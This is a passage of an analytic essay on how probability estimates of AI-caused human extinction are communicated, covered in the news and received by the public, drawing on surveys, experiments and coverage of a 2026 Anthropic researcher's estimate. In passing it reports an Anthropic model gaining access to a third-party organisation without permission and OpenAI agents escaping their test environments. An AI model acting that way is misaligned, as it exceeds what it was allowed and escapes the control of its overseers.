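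The 17% is also less dramatic than it sounds. If it compares accounts that are always confident with accounts that never are, then an account with a ten-percentage-point higher share of confident predictions would have only about 1.6% more followers. The direction of cause and effect is uncertain too, because most accounts had gathered followers long before these playoffs, and people with large audiences may feel freer to talk boldly. "Destroy" also predicts a one-sided game as well as expressing confidence, so fans may have been enjoying the insult to the other team.

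### Political experts on television

Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting forecasts from political and economic experts. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that some 280 experts, all anonymous volunteers, made around 28,000 predictions, and that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt themselves more. Hedgehogs were much more likely to call an event "certain" or "impossible", and their forecasts were worse than the foxes'.

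In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says that the media flock to pundits who combine confidence with a powerful story, and that events experts considered 90% likely happened only about 70% of the time. *The Limits of Expertise* (The Scholar's Stage) quotes his finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* (Reason) quotes a review by Menand that goes further, saying that experts become less accurate as their fame and self-confidence rise.

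The economist Bryan Caplan objects in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) that Tetlock deliberately chose hard, controversial questions and left out questions experts would have found too easy. This would make experts in general look worse than they are, but it doesn't explain why famous experts were more overconfident, since they presumably faced similar questions.

Tetlock's data also can't show that confidence made the experts famous. Fame may have made them overconfident, perhaps because interviewers kept asking them about subjects outside their specialty. To explain why confident experts get on television, Tetlock imagines a producer choosing between a guest who firmly predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia and one who thinks that nothing much will change. The producer would surely pick the first guest, but a coup is also a better story, and a guest who was certain that nothing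 would change might not get invited either.

Hedgehogs can also build a reputation on a few successes. Tetlock says in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that they make more than their share of the most spectacular correct predictions, though their overall record is worse. Suppose a hedgehog gives a 90% chance to ten dramatic events that each really have a 10% chance. On average one of them happens, and the hedgehog can claim to have predicted it. A fox who said 10% every time couldn't make that claim, but would have an average Brier penalty of 0.09, compared with the hedgehog's 0.73.

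Some audiences may follow pundits for reasons other than accuracy. In a reply to Gardner and Tetlock, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that people want to be entertained and to associate themselves with someone impressive. He had heard that a large media firm in the Washington area dropped a project to collect pundits' track records because readers weren't interested. If he is right, publishing forecasters' scores wouldn't do much to reduce how much audiences reward certainty.

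John Cochrane, another economist, defended the hedgehogs. He thinks a few simple principles are a good guide to what a policy would do, though a poor guide to what will happen next. In 1968 Milton Friedman argued from basic economic logic that continued inflation wouldn't keep unemployment down, and he was right. Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it with present techniques is also a conditional forecast from a few principles. But economists have seen the effects of many taxes and tariffs, while nobody has seen the effects of building superintelligence.

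### Certain language on social media

Pezzuti, Leonhardt and Warren (2021) found in *Certainty in Language Increases Consumer Engagement on Social Media* that companies' Facebook and Twitter posts got more likes, comments and shares when they used words such as "always", "everything" and "forever". The study covered more than 15,000 posts, according to Advertising Week's *Expressing Certainty in Social Media Messages Engages Consumers*. In two experiments, wording that expressed certainty made brands seem more powerful, which increased engagement. However, a company that promises its soft drink will "always" refresh you isn't making a forecast, and people don't expect it to discuss the evidence against its claim.

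Two studies of posts on X suggest the opposite. *Linguistic Uncertainty and Engagement in Arabic-Language X (formerly Twitter) Discourse* (2026) classified 16,695 posts, about 30% of them as uncertain. The uncertain posts averaged 23.7 likes, reposts and replies combined, compared with 15.6 for the others. They still had about 25% more engagement after the analysis controlled for other features of the posts. But all the measured features together explained only about 5% of the variation in engagement, so a post's wording is a poor guide to how much it will get.

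*Linguistic Uncertainty and Reply Engagement on X* (2026) repeated the analysis on other subjects and found that the difference was mainly in replies. Uncertain posts received 82% more replies than certain ones, but only 13% more reposts and 3% more likes. Allowing for other features reduced the difference in replies to about 13%. Replies are a poor measure of trust, because a post that expresses doubt may invite readers to supply an answer or start an argument. An uncertain post about AI catastrophe could also get many replies from people who think the question is silly.

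In *Numeric social-media posts engage people with climate science*, climate scientists' tweets that contained numbers got 16.9% more retweets but 5.2% fewer likes than those without. People may pass on a statistic because it is useful or alarming, even if they don't enjoy reading it. The study compared tweets with and without numbers, so it can't show whether "3.38%" would spread further than "about 3%".

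Berger (2023) reports in *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* that angry and anxious writing holds readers' attention, but warns that a result for one kind of engagement may not apply to another. A prediction of extinction is likely to make people anxious whether the writer says 10% or 99%, so a widely shared post could owe its popularity more to the subject than to the writer's certainty.

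### Which kind of certainty pays?

The studies measured different things under the name of confidence. The table sorts them by the kind of certainty they tested.

| Kind of certainty | Studies in which it helped | Studies in which it didn't help or backfired |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme probability | Price and Stone; Sah and colleagues, when nobody could check | Sah and colleagues, when errors were visible; Palmeira and Heath, among reflective people |
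| Exact figure | Radzevick and Moore | Gaertig and Simmons (2018); Gaertig and Simmons (2023) |
| Confident manner | Gaertig and Simmons (2018); Smith and Wooten; Pezzuti and colleagues | The two studies of posts on X |

Tetlock's experts could go in the first or last row, because the hedgehogs among them both gave more extreme forecasts and argued for them more forcefully. The evidence about exact figures is the least relevant to p(doom). An adviser who gives a narrow range for someone's weight is claiming to know roughly what that person weighs, but a forecaster who says 3.38% isn't claiming to know whether doom will happen.

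The 2018 experiments are the best evidence that audiences reward a confident manner, because they varied the adviser's manner separately from the advice. They suggest that a forecaster could benefit from sounding confident without giving an extreme number. "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone this century", said without apology, resembles the advice that the Cubs had a 57% chance of winning. Geoffrey Hinton gives a similar figure but calls such estimates wild guesses, which is closer to saying "I am not sure". If the results carry over from baseball, admitting that he is guessing might hurt his credibility more than giving a low number does.

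Researchers who take Valentine's advice and explain that there are no good models before they give a number may therefore lose some of their audience's trust to people who leave the warning out. They might stay honest and lose less trust by giving a best guess with a range, such as "about 10%, and I'd be surprised if it were under 2% or over 30%", since listeners in the experiments didn't punish advisers for ranges.

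## Do extreme estimates dominate news coverage of AI extinction risk?

If audiences reward certainty, journalists have a reason to quote the people who sound most certain. A reporter who wants two sides could quote only Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks doom is almost inevitable, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is less likely than a fatal asteroid strike. Readers would then learn little about the views most common among researchers, whose median estimate in surveys is about 5%.

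### Who gets quoted

In Scribner's explainer for Axios, the passage on the odds of doom begins with the two extremes, Yampolskiy's 99.99% and LeCun's remark about a nuclear holocaust. Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton come next, with figures between 10% and 25%, so three of the five people cited are in the middle. Another Axios article from the same day, on how the debate reached the public, cites those three and Evan Hubinger, and names nobody at either extreme.

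Shendruk's table of five estimates leans toward the high end. Eliezer Yudkowsky is at over 95% and Dan Hendrycks at over 80%, with Amodei and Musk in the middle. Sam Altman is at "over 0%", which could mean almost any probability. One or two of the five are extreme, depending on the cutoff. If it is 90%, Hendrycks's "over 80%" could fall on either side.

Sometimes an extreme figure appears in a story about something else. Windows Central's *Anthropic researchers say next-generation AI models will reduce humans to "meat robots"* is about a podcast on the pace of AI progress, but its first paragraph gives Yampolskiy's 99.999999%. The site also ran a story about Amodei's 25%.

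Mid-range estimates made headlines well before 2026. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported Paul Christiano's estimate of the chance that AI would take over and leave many or most humans dead. Fortune also reported that, in the same interview, Christiano said the chance of doom might be as high as 50-50 soon after AI reached human level. The headline used the lower number, which referred to the more vivid outcome.

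The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses certainty, although it is conditional and gives no probability. When Soares appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host first asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all if people built it. The episode's introduction includes the questions of whether this scenario is a realistic prediction or a worst-case thought experiment, and how much uncertainty people should tolerate. Neither description of the scenario suits someone who thinks it is 10% likely. A title like this pushes interviewers toward a yes-or-no question, but one podcast doesn't show how the press as a whole received the book.

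### What researchers have counted

Researchers measure how common a pattern is in news coverage through content analysis, which means sorting many articles by the same rules. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), one of the largest such studies on AI risk, draws on 42,853 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 168 news outlets in 27 countries. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the harms each article mentioned, which yielded 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles.

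The researchers sorted the harms into six categories. Societal risks ranked first and existential risks fifth, ahead of only environmental ones, so extinction was a fairly small part of what journalists wrote about AI's dangers in those years. The ranking may not hold for every kind of newspaper, because the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, and many of the rest were behind paywalls.

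The same team looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), using 31,252 articles. Left-wing US outlets wrote most about social, economic and environmental risks, and right-wing ones about people misusing AI. The paper also mentions an earlier study of headlines, by Roe and Perkins, that found no strong polarization between left-wing and right-wing outlets. That difference could be small even if every outlet quoted only the extreme estimates of Yampolskiy and LeCun.

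Other researchers have studied the tone of coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage focused more on risk after ChatGPT came out, and that writers more often mentioned "AI risks" without saying what they were. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, cites a finding by Nguyen that 47% of articles centered on AI explicitly discussed risks. An older review of 30 studies, described in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that coverage was largely positive and concerned with economics. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis that found three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, more critical of AI than people had assumed.

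Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reports that a Columbia University study of early ChatGPT coverage found "extreme utopian and dystopian depictions". This is the finding closest to the complaint about extremes, but it concerns extreme outcomes rather than extreme probability estimates. People can give an extreme outcome a middling probability, as Amodei did with his 25% estimate.

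Horvathova closely read selected articles for a dissertation at the London School of Economics on how British news media portray AI as an existential risk. This method can show how journalists frame the danger, but not how often they quote each kind of estimate.

No known study has counted the p(doom) figures in news articles, so nobody knows whether extremes dominate. Interpreting such a count would also require knowing how common extreme views are among people willing to give a number. Suppose 40% of the estimates that journalists quote are extreme. If 40% of the people willing to give a number hold extreme views, journalists are quoting them in proportion to their availability. If only 10% do, journalists are quoting each extreme person six times as often as each moderate one: (0.4 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.6 ÷ 0.9) = 6.

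### Hubinger's post

The best-documented recent case began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon posted about resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability.

Hubinger replied within hours. Some outlets, including The Next Web, date his reply to the following day, but the journalist Yashar Ali's summary of it is timestamped 4:24 a.m. GMT on 9 September (Ali, 2026), which was still the evening of the 8th in California.

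Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) reproduces Hubinger's whole post. He began, "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He ended by saying that Anthropic was doing its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to" find one.

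In a follow-up, he wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic's latest risk report also said. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and said this process was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

Hubinger wrote "we" when he said that AI could kill everyone but "I" when he gave his 10% estimate, so his post doesn't show how many of his colleagues share that estimate. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also backed Coxon, but he gave no percentage in the statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Axios also noted in that article that nobody was warning of an imminent threat.

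The BBC's report, which a reader shared in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), gave the number and the deadline in its first sentence and then the low risk from present models. GDN Online carried what appears to be a later version of the same report. It says that Hubinger didn't explain how AI might wipe people out, and that his post had more than 10 million views. It also quotes Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI. She was shocked by the posts, thought some of it could be "PR and marketing", and said she would plead with investors to stay away from a company with such values.

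The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) leaves out the estimate's deadline. CBS's television report included it, but the video appeared online under the title of a different story, *Anthropic model gains access to third-party organization without permission, company says*.

Both the BBC and CBS wrote of a 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans. Read literally, this is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will. A doctor who is only 10% sure that a mushroom could kill someone thinks the chance that it will kill them is below 10%. Hubinger's wording is also loose, but he almost certainly meant the chance that AI will kill all humans.

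### How the story changed as it spread

Other writers altered the speaker, the date or both. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon and moves the deadline from about 2036 to 2030. The article itself attributes both correctly. The headline seems to combine Hubinger's "within the next decade" with Coxon's "by the end of the decade", which suggests 2030. Shendruk, who also moved the deadline to 2030, may have confused the two phrases in the same way.

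Moving the date earlier makes the estimate much more alarming. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year. A 10% chance by the end of 2030, a little over four years after the post, would be about 2.4% a year.

The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, gives the right year but attributes the deadline to the wrong person. Coxon, who quit, had worked on training models rather than on safety, and it was Hubinger who gave the ten-year deadline. The headline also omits the percentage. The headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, omits it too, and combines Coxon's words with Hubinger's deadline inside one pair of quotation marks.

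Alaskan radio station 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) went further, replacing the decade with "soon" and giving the number only in the summary. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) keeps "more than 10%" in its headline but wrongly calls Hubinger a former employee. The post was unusual because he was still working at Anthropic.

Smaller changes also affected the meaning. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than" and added in the opening sentence that the danger applied "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not set. Someone who thinks safeguards will probably work could give a much higher figure for a world without them. Chen put "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" in quotation marks, though Hubinger had written that Anthropic did "not yet" have one.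 The Next Web wrote that Anthropic wasn't on a path to finding a plan, which is firmer than Hubinger's "not clearly on track".

The BBC, Fox Business and Maxwell included his reassurance about current models in their reports, but Chen, Leong and The Next Web left it out.

Of the nine news headlines from the BBC, CBS, Fox Business, Maxwell, Briefly, Chen, Leong, Williamson and 650 KENI, six give the 10% figure, three give no number, and none raises it. Writers misidentified the speaker more often than they misstated the probability, perhaps because a figure is easy to copy, while "an Anthropic researcher" could describe two men in the same story. The headlines are not a random sample, and they weren't all written independently. Nairobi Law Monthly, for example, opened with almost the same sentence as the BBC.

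### Did a moderate number win?

Six of the nine headlines used Hubinger's 10% estimate, although more extreme ones were easy to find. Yampolskiy's and Yudkowsky's were on public lists, and Hubinger himself had earlier put the chance of existential risk at around 80%. This counts against the idea that the press simply prefers figures near 0% or 100%.

Hubinger's estimate looks modest beside 99.99% but high beside the LEAP survey, in which the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's figure is at least five times as high, with no upper limit, for a worse outcome and a much earlier deadline. The outcome is also the worst possible for humanity's survival, and editors may have chosen the story for the words "kill all humans" rather than for the number.

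A reader on Hacker News, a technology forum, asked whether the BBC would have reported on an Anthropic employee who put the chance of extinction at 0%. It probably would not have, unless the employee had an unusual job or story. The press could therefore favor alarming estimates, whether they are 10% or 99%, and coverage would then neglect low estimates rather than middling ones.

Coxon's post drew the largest audience but gave no number, so a number can't explain its reach either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post with two earlier resignations over safety. The table adds Hubinger's reply and a later count for Coxon from Fortune (2026).

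| Post on X | Probability given | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | None | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | None | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | None | Over 150 million within two days |
| Evan Hubinger replies, September 2026 | Over 10% | Over 10 million |

Coxon and Leike made similar complaints, but Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views. The counts cover different periods, and a view doesn't necessarily mean that someone read the post.

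Hubinger's support may explain the attention. Axios said it made the warning "vastly more explosive", and The Next Web argued that the estimate was news because the person paid to work on the problem was willing to state it in his own name. Nearly all the headlines mention Anthropic, which fits that explanation. But Amodei, who holds a more senior job there, gave a higher number a year earlier and drew far less reaction. He said only that things might go "really, really badly", and explicit mentions of death seem to attract more coverage. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the news with a figure that conveys almost nothing about the likelihood, in NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*.

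Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing. When Hinton left Google in 2023, few people were angry about AI. By September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that 64% of respondents didn't think building data centers rapidly was a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. People who resent an industry, even over bills, may be more willing to believe it is dangerous. One weakness in this explanation is that, by Lichtenberg's own account, opinion on data centers turned in February and March 2026, yet Sharma's resignation that February reached only about a million views. OpenAI's agents had also escaped from their test environments in July, which may have done more than resentment to make Coxon's warning believable.

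Chance could explain much of the gap. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. A cascade can spread true or false claims, and it can turn a small early advantage into a large one. Suppose 1,000 people see a post at first, and every 100 viewers pass it on to 90 new ones. The post will eventually reach 10,000 people. If every 100 viewers pass it on to 99 new ones instead, it will reach 100,000. Sharing rises by a tenth but the audience grows tenfold, so two posts' view counts can differ far more than their appeal does.

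The September episode can't establish what the number contributed, because the speaker, wording, timing and luck all changed at once. A news site could test the number's effect by publishing one story about Hubinger and randomly showing some readers a headline with his 10% estimate and others a headline with no number. To test whether readers prefer extreme estimates, it would need a second story quoting two researchers with similar jobs, one at 10% and one at 99%, and would vary which of them appeared in the headline.

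## What hearing these numbers does to an audience

Defenders of p(doom), such as Zvi Mowshowitz, think it alerts people to the danger. Critics expect it to frighten people, put them off or distract them from other problems. Someone can hear a number and decide that catastrophe is more likely without worrying more, supporting a new law or trusting whoever gave it. Researchers have studied each of these reactions, but mostly with arguments, headlines and statistics on other subjects.

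### Belief: an evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed the arguments with him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 people.

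Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by a whole answer range, which makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
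|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This may be because the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. Attendees rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, though, and someone who had just heard a surprising argument might have decided they hadn't known much. The fall among experts comes from two people.

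Attendees also became more confident in their estimates. The share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence grew most among those who had heard only a little before.

People who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical, as their high starting average suggests. The study also had no comparison group, such as people who went to a different talk. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they felt he expected it.

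The "unimpeded" condition makes the change harder to interpret. Suppose a woman arrives thinking that extinction is 50% likely if nobody restrains the companies and 10% likely if governments step in, which she thinks has a 20% chance of happening. Her overall estimate is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

The talk persuades her that the unimpeded risk is 70%, but also that governments are 60% likely to act. Her overall estimate is now

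0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%

The survey would count her as more pessimistic, although her p(doom) has fallen.

The experts at Harvard did not change their views, which fits the results of a survey by Severin Field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that short written warnings had no clear effect on AI experts.

### Worry: do warnings distract people?

Shendruk thinks people who focus on extinction may worry less about the harm AI is doing today. She points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including one in which scammers used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Harford complains that AI forecasts distract people from nuclear war, terrorism, climate change and pandemics.

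The best test of Shendruk's claim is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

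The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
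| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, whereas distraction would cause decreases. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. After that adjustment, only the 0.18 increase is clearly significant.

The drop of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against a cutoff of 0.05. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop. Its margin of error was about 0.29 points either way, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

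Participants could rate every danger highly, because worrying about one didn't require them to worry less about another. But newspapers have only one front page and legislatures have limited time, so extinction could displace other subjects there even if no reader's concerns change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

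*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists what critics would have to establish to show that talk of extinction distracts institutions, including that such talk increases investment in AI and that the investment then draws attention away from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investment and the investment made people worry about extinction.

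Harford's version remains untested. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about the importance of other issues in society, but their main article gives no results for that question.

### Polls before and after September 2026

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. That November YouGov (2023) got slightly lower figures, 18% and 25%. In June 2025 YouGov found more people concerned than in March, so concern was growing again before the warnings of September 2026.

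Liberals may account for nearly all of the change in concern since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reported that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same advances in AI and could read the same warnings, so how people respond seems to depend partly on their politics.

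These answers measure worry better than belief. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out that people asked "how concerned" they are might answer according to how likely extinction is or how bad it would be. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.1% could honestly say "very concerned".

Quinnipiac University asked Americans in March 2026, and again after the September warnings, whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% expected more harm than good, little changed from March. The same poll found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People may keep daily life and extinction fairly separate, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants seemed to.

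Another poll, which the firm Public First ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September, asked about the risk of AI destroying humanity. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 17% of respondents thought this was almost certain, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none. The answers were in words, so nobody can convert them into an average p(doom).

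News outlets summarized the poll differently. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combines the first two groups, although people who saw a small risk also thought AI could end humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk", which understates the views of the 17%.

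High figures like these were not new. Android Central had reported on an October 2025 YouGov survey under a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. Some people must have accepted both, which suggests that many hadn't thought much about either.

### Support for action

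Believing that AI may kill everyone doesn't necessarily make people treat it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but most of them, 25% of all voters surveyed, didn't rank AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that highly. Since 6% ranked it that highly overall, about two-thirds of those voters must have had other reasons.

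Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public action because people avoid the subject of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones. But a message that makes people worry about their jobs may lead them to support retraining programs rather than limits on superintelligence, so the better message depends on what a campaigner wants.

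Before the talk at Harvard, 93% of the matched attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so that share could not rise much. Afterward 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement.

After the September warnings, most Americans wanted some restraint, but how much restraint they wanted depended on the options pollsters gave them. In the Politico poll, 48% supported a pause in developing more advanced systems and 31% wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac University offered four choices, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. Without earlier answers to the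 same questions, nobody can tell how much of the support for restraint came from the warnings.

### Trust: the cost of admitting uncertainty

Only 24% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. An AI executive who gives a p(doom) is therefore speaking to a skeptical audience, and may wonder whether admitting uncertainty will lower that trust further.

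van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this with ordinary statistics. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read about the number of tigers in India, global warming or unemployment in Britain. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate, 1,484,000. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third said that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows average trust across the three subjects, on a seven-point scale.

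| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a statement of uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the statement reduced it by 0.55. This means a randomly chosen person who saw the range would trust the number more than a randomly chosen person who saw only the estimate about 46% of the time. For someone who saw the statement, it would be about 35%. If neither had any effect, both figures would be 50%.

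The researchers then changed a live article on the BBC News website. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among 1,531 people who answered questions afterward, those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

Those figures described the present or the past, whereas p(doom) is about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds. In 12 countries, 10,519 people read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, ranges had similarly little effect on trust in projections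 of future deaths. Statements that mentioned uncertainty without giving a range could lower trust in both the number and the source.

Not every result agrees. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a range for future Covid deaths expressed less trust in scientists. People also interpret ranges differently. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between a quarter and a half of participants in several older studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

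Overall, this research supports giving a best guess with a range, as the studies of sports advice did, rather than a single number with a note that it is very uncertain.

The Covid range, however, came from patient records. Kerr and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number from doubts about the evidence behind it, and they tested only the first. Geoffrey Hinton expressed the second when he called p(doom) estimates wild guesses. A range for p(doom) might even mislead people into thinking that someone had calculated its limits.

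### What nobody has tested

No experiment appears to have compared people's reactions to different probabilities of AI catastrophe, so it is not known whether "10%" alarms people more than "a serious risk", or whether 90% affects them more than 10%. A high number might persuade some people to demand action and convince others that action is pointless. It is also unknown whether AI executives gain or lose trust when they admit their product is dangerous but continue to build it.

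A basic test wouldn't be expensive. Researchers would need about 700 people for each version of a message to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Hoes and Gilardi's last experiment had about 1,200 in each group. It would be much harder to find out how hearing such numbers for years affects people, since some might join a campaign and others might stop listening.
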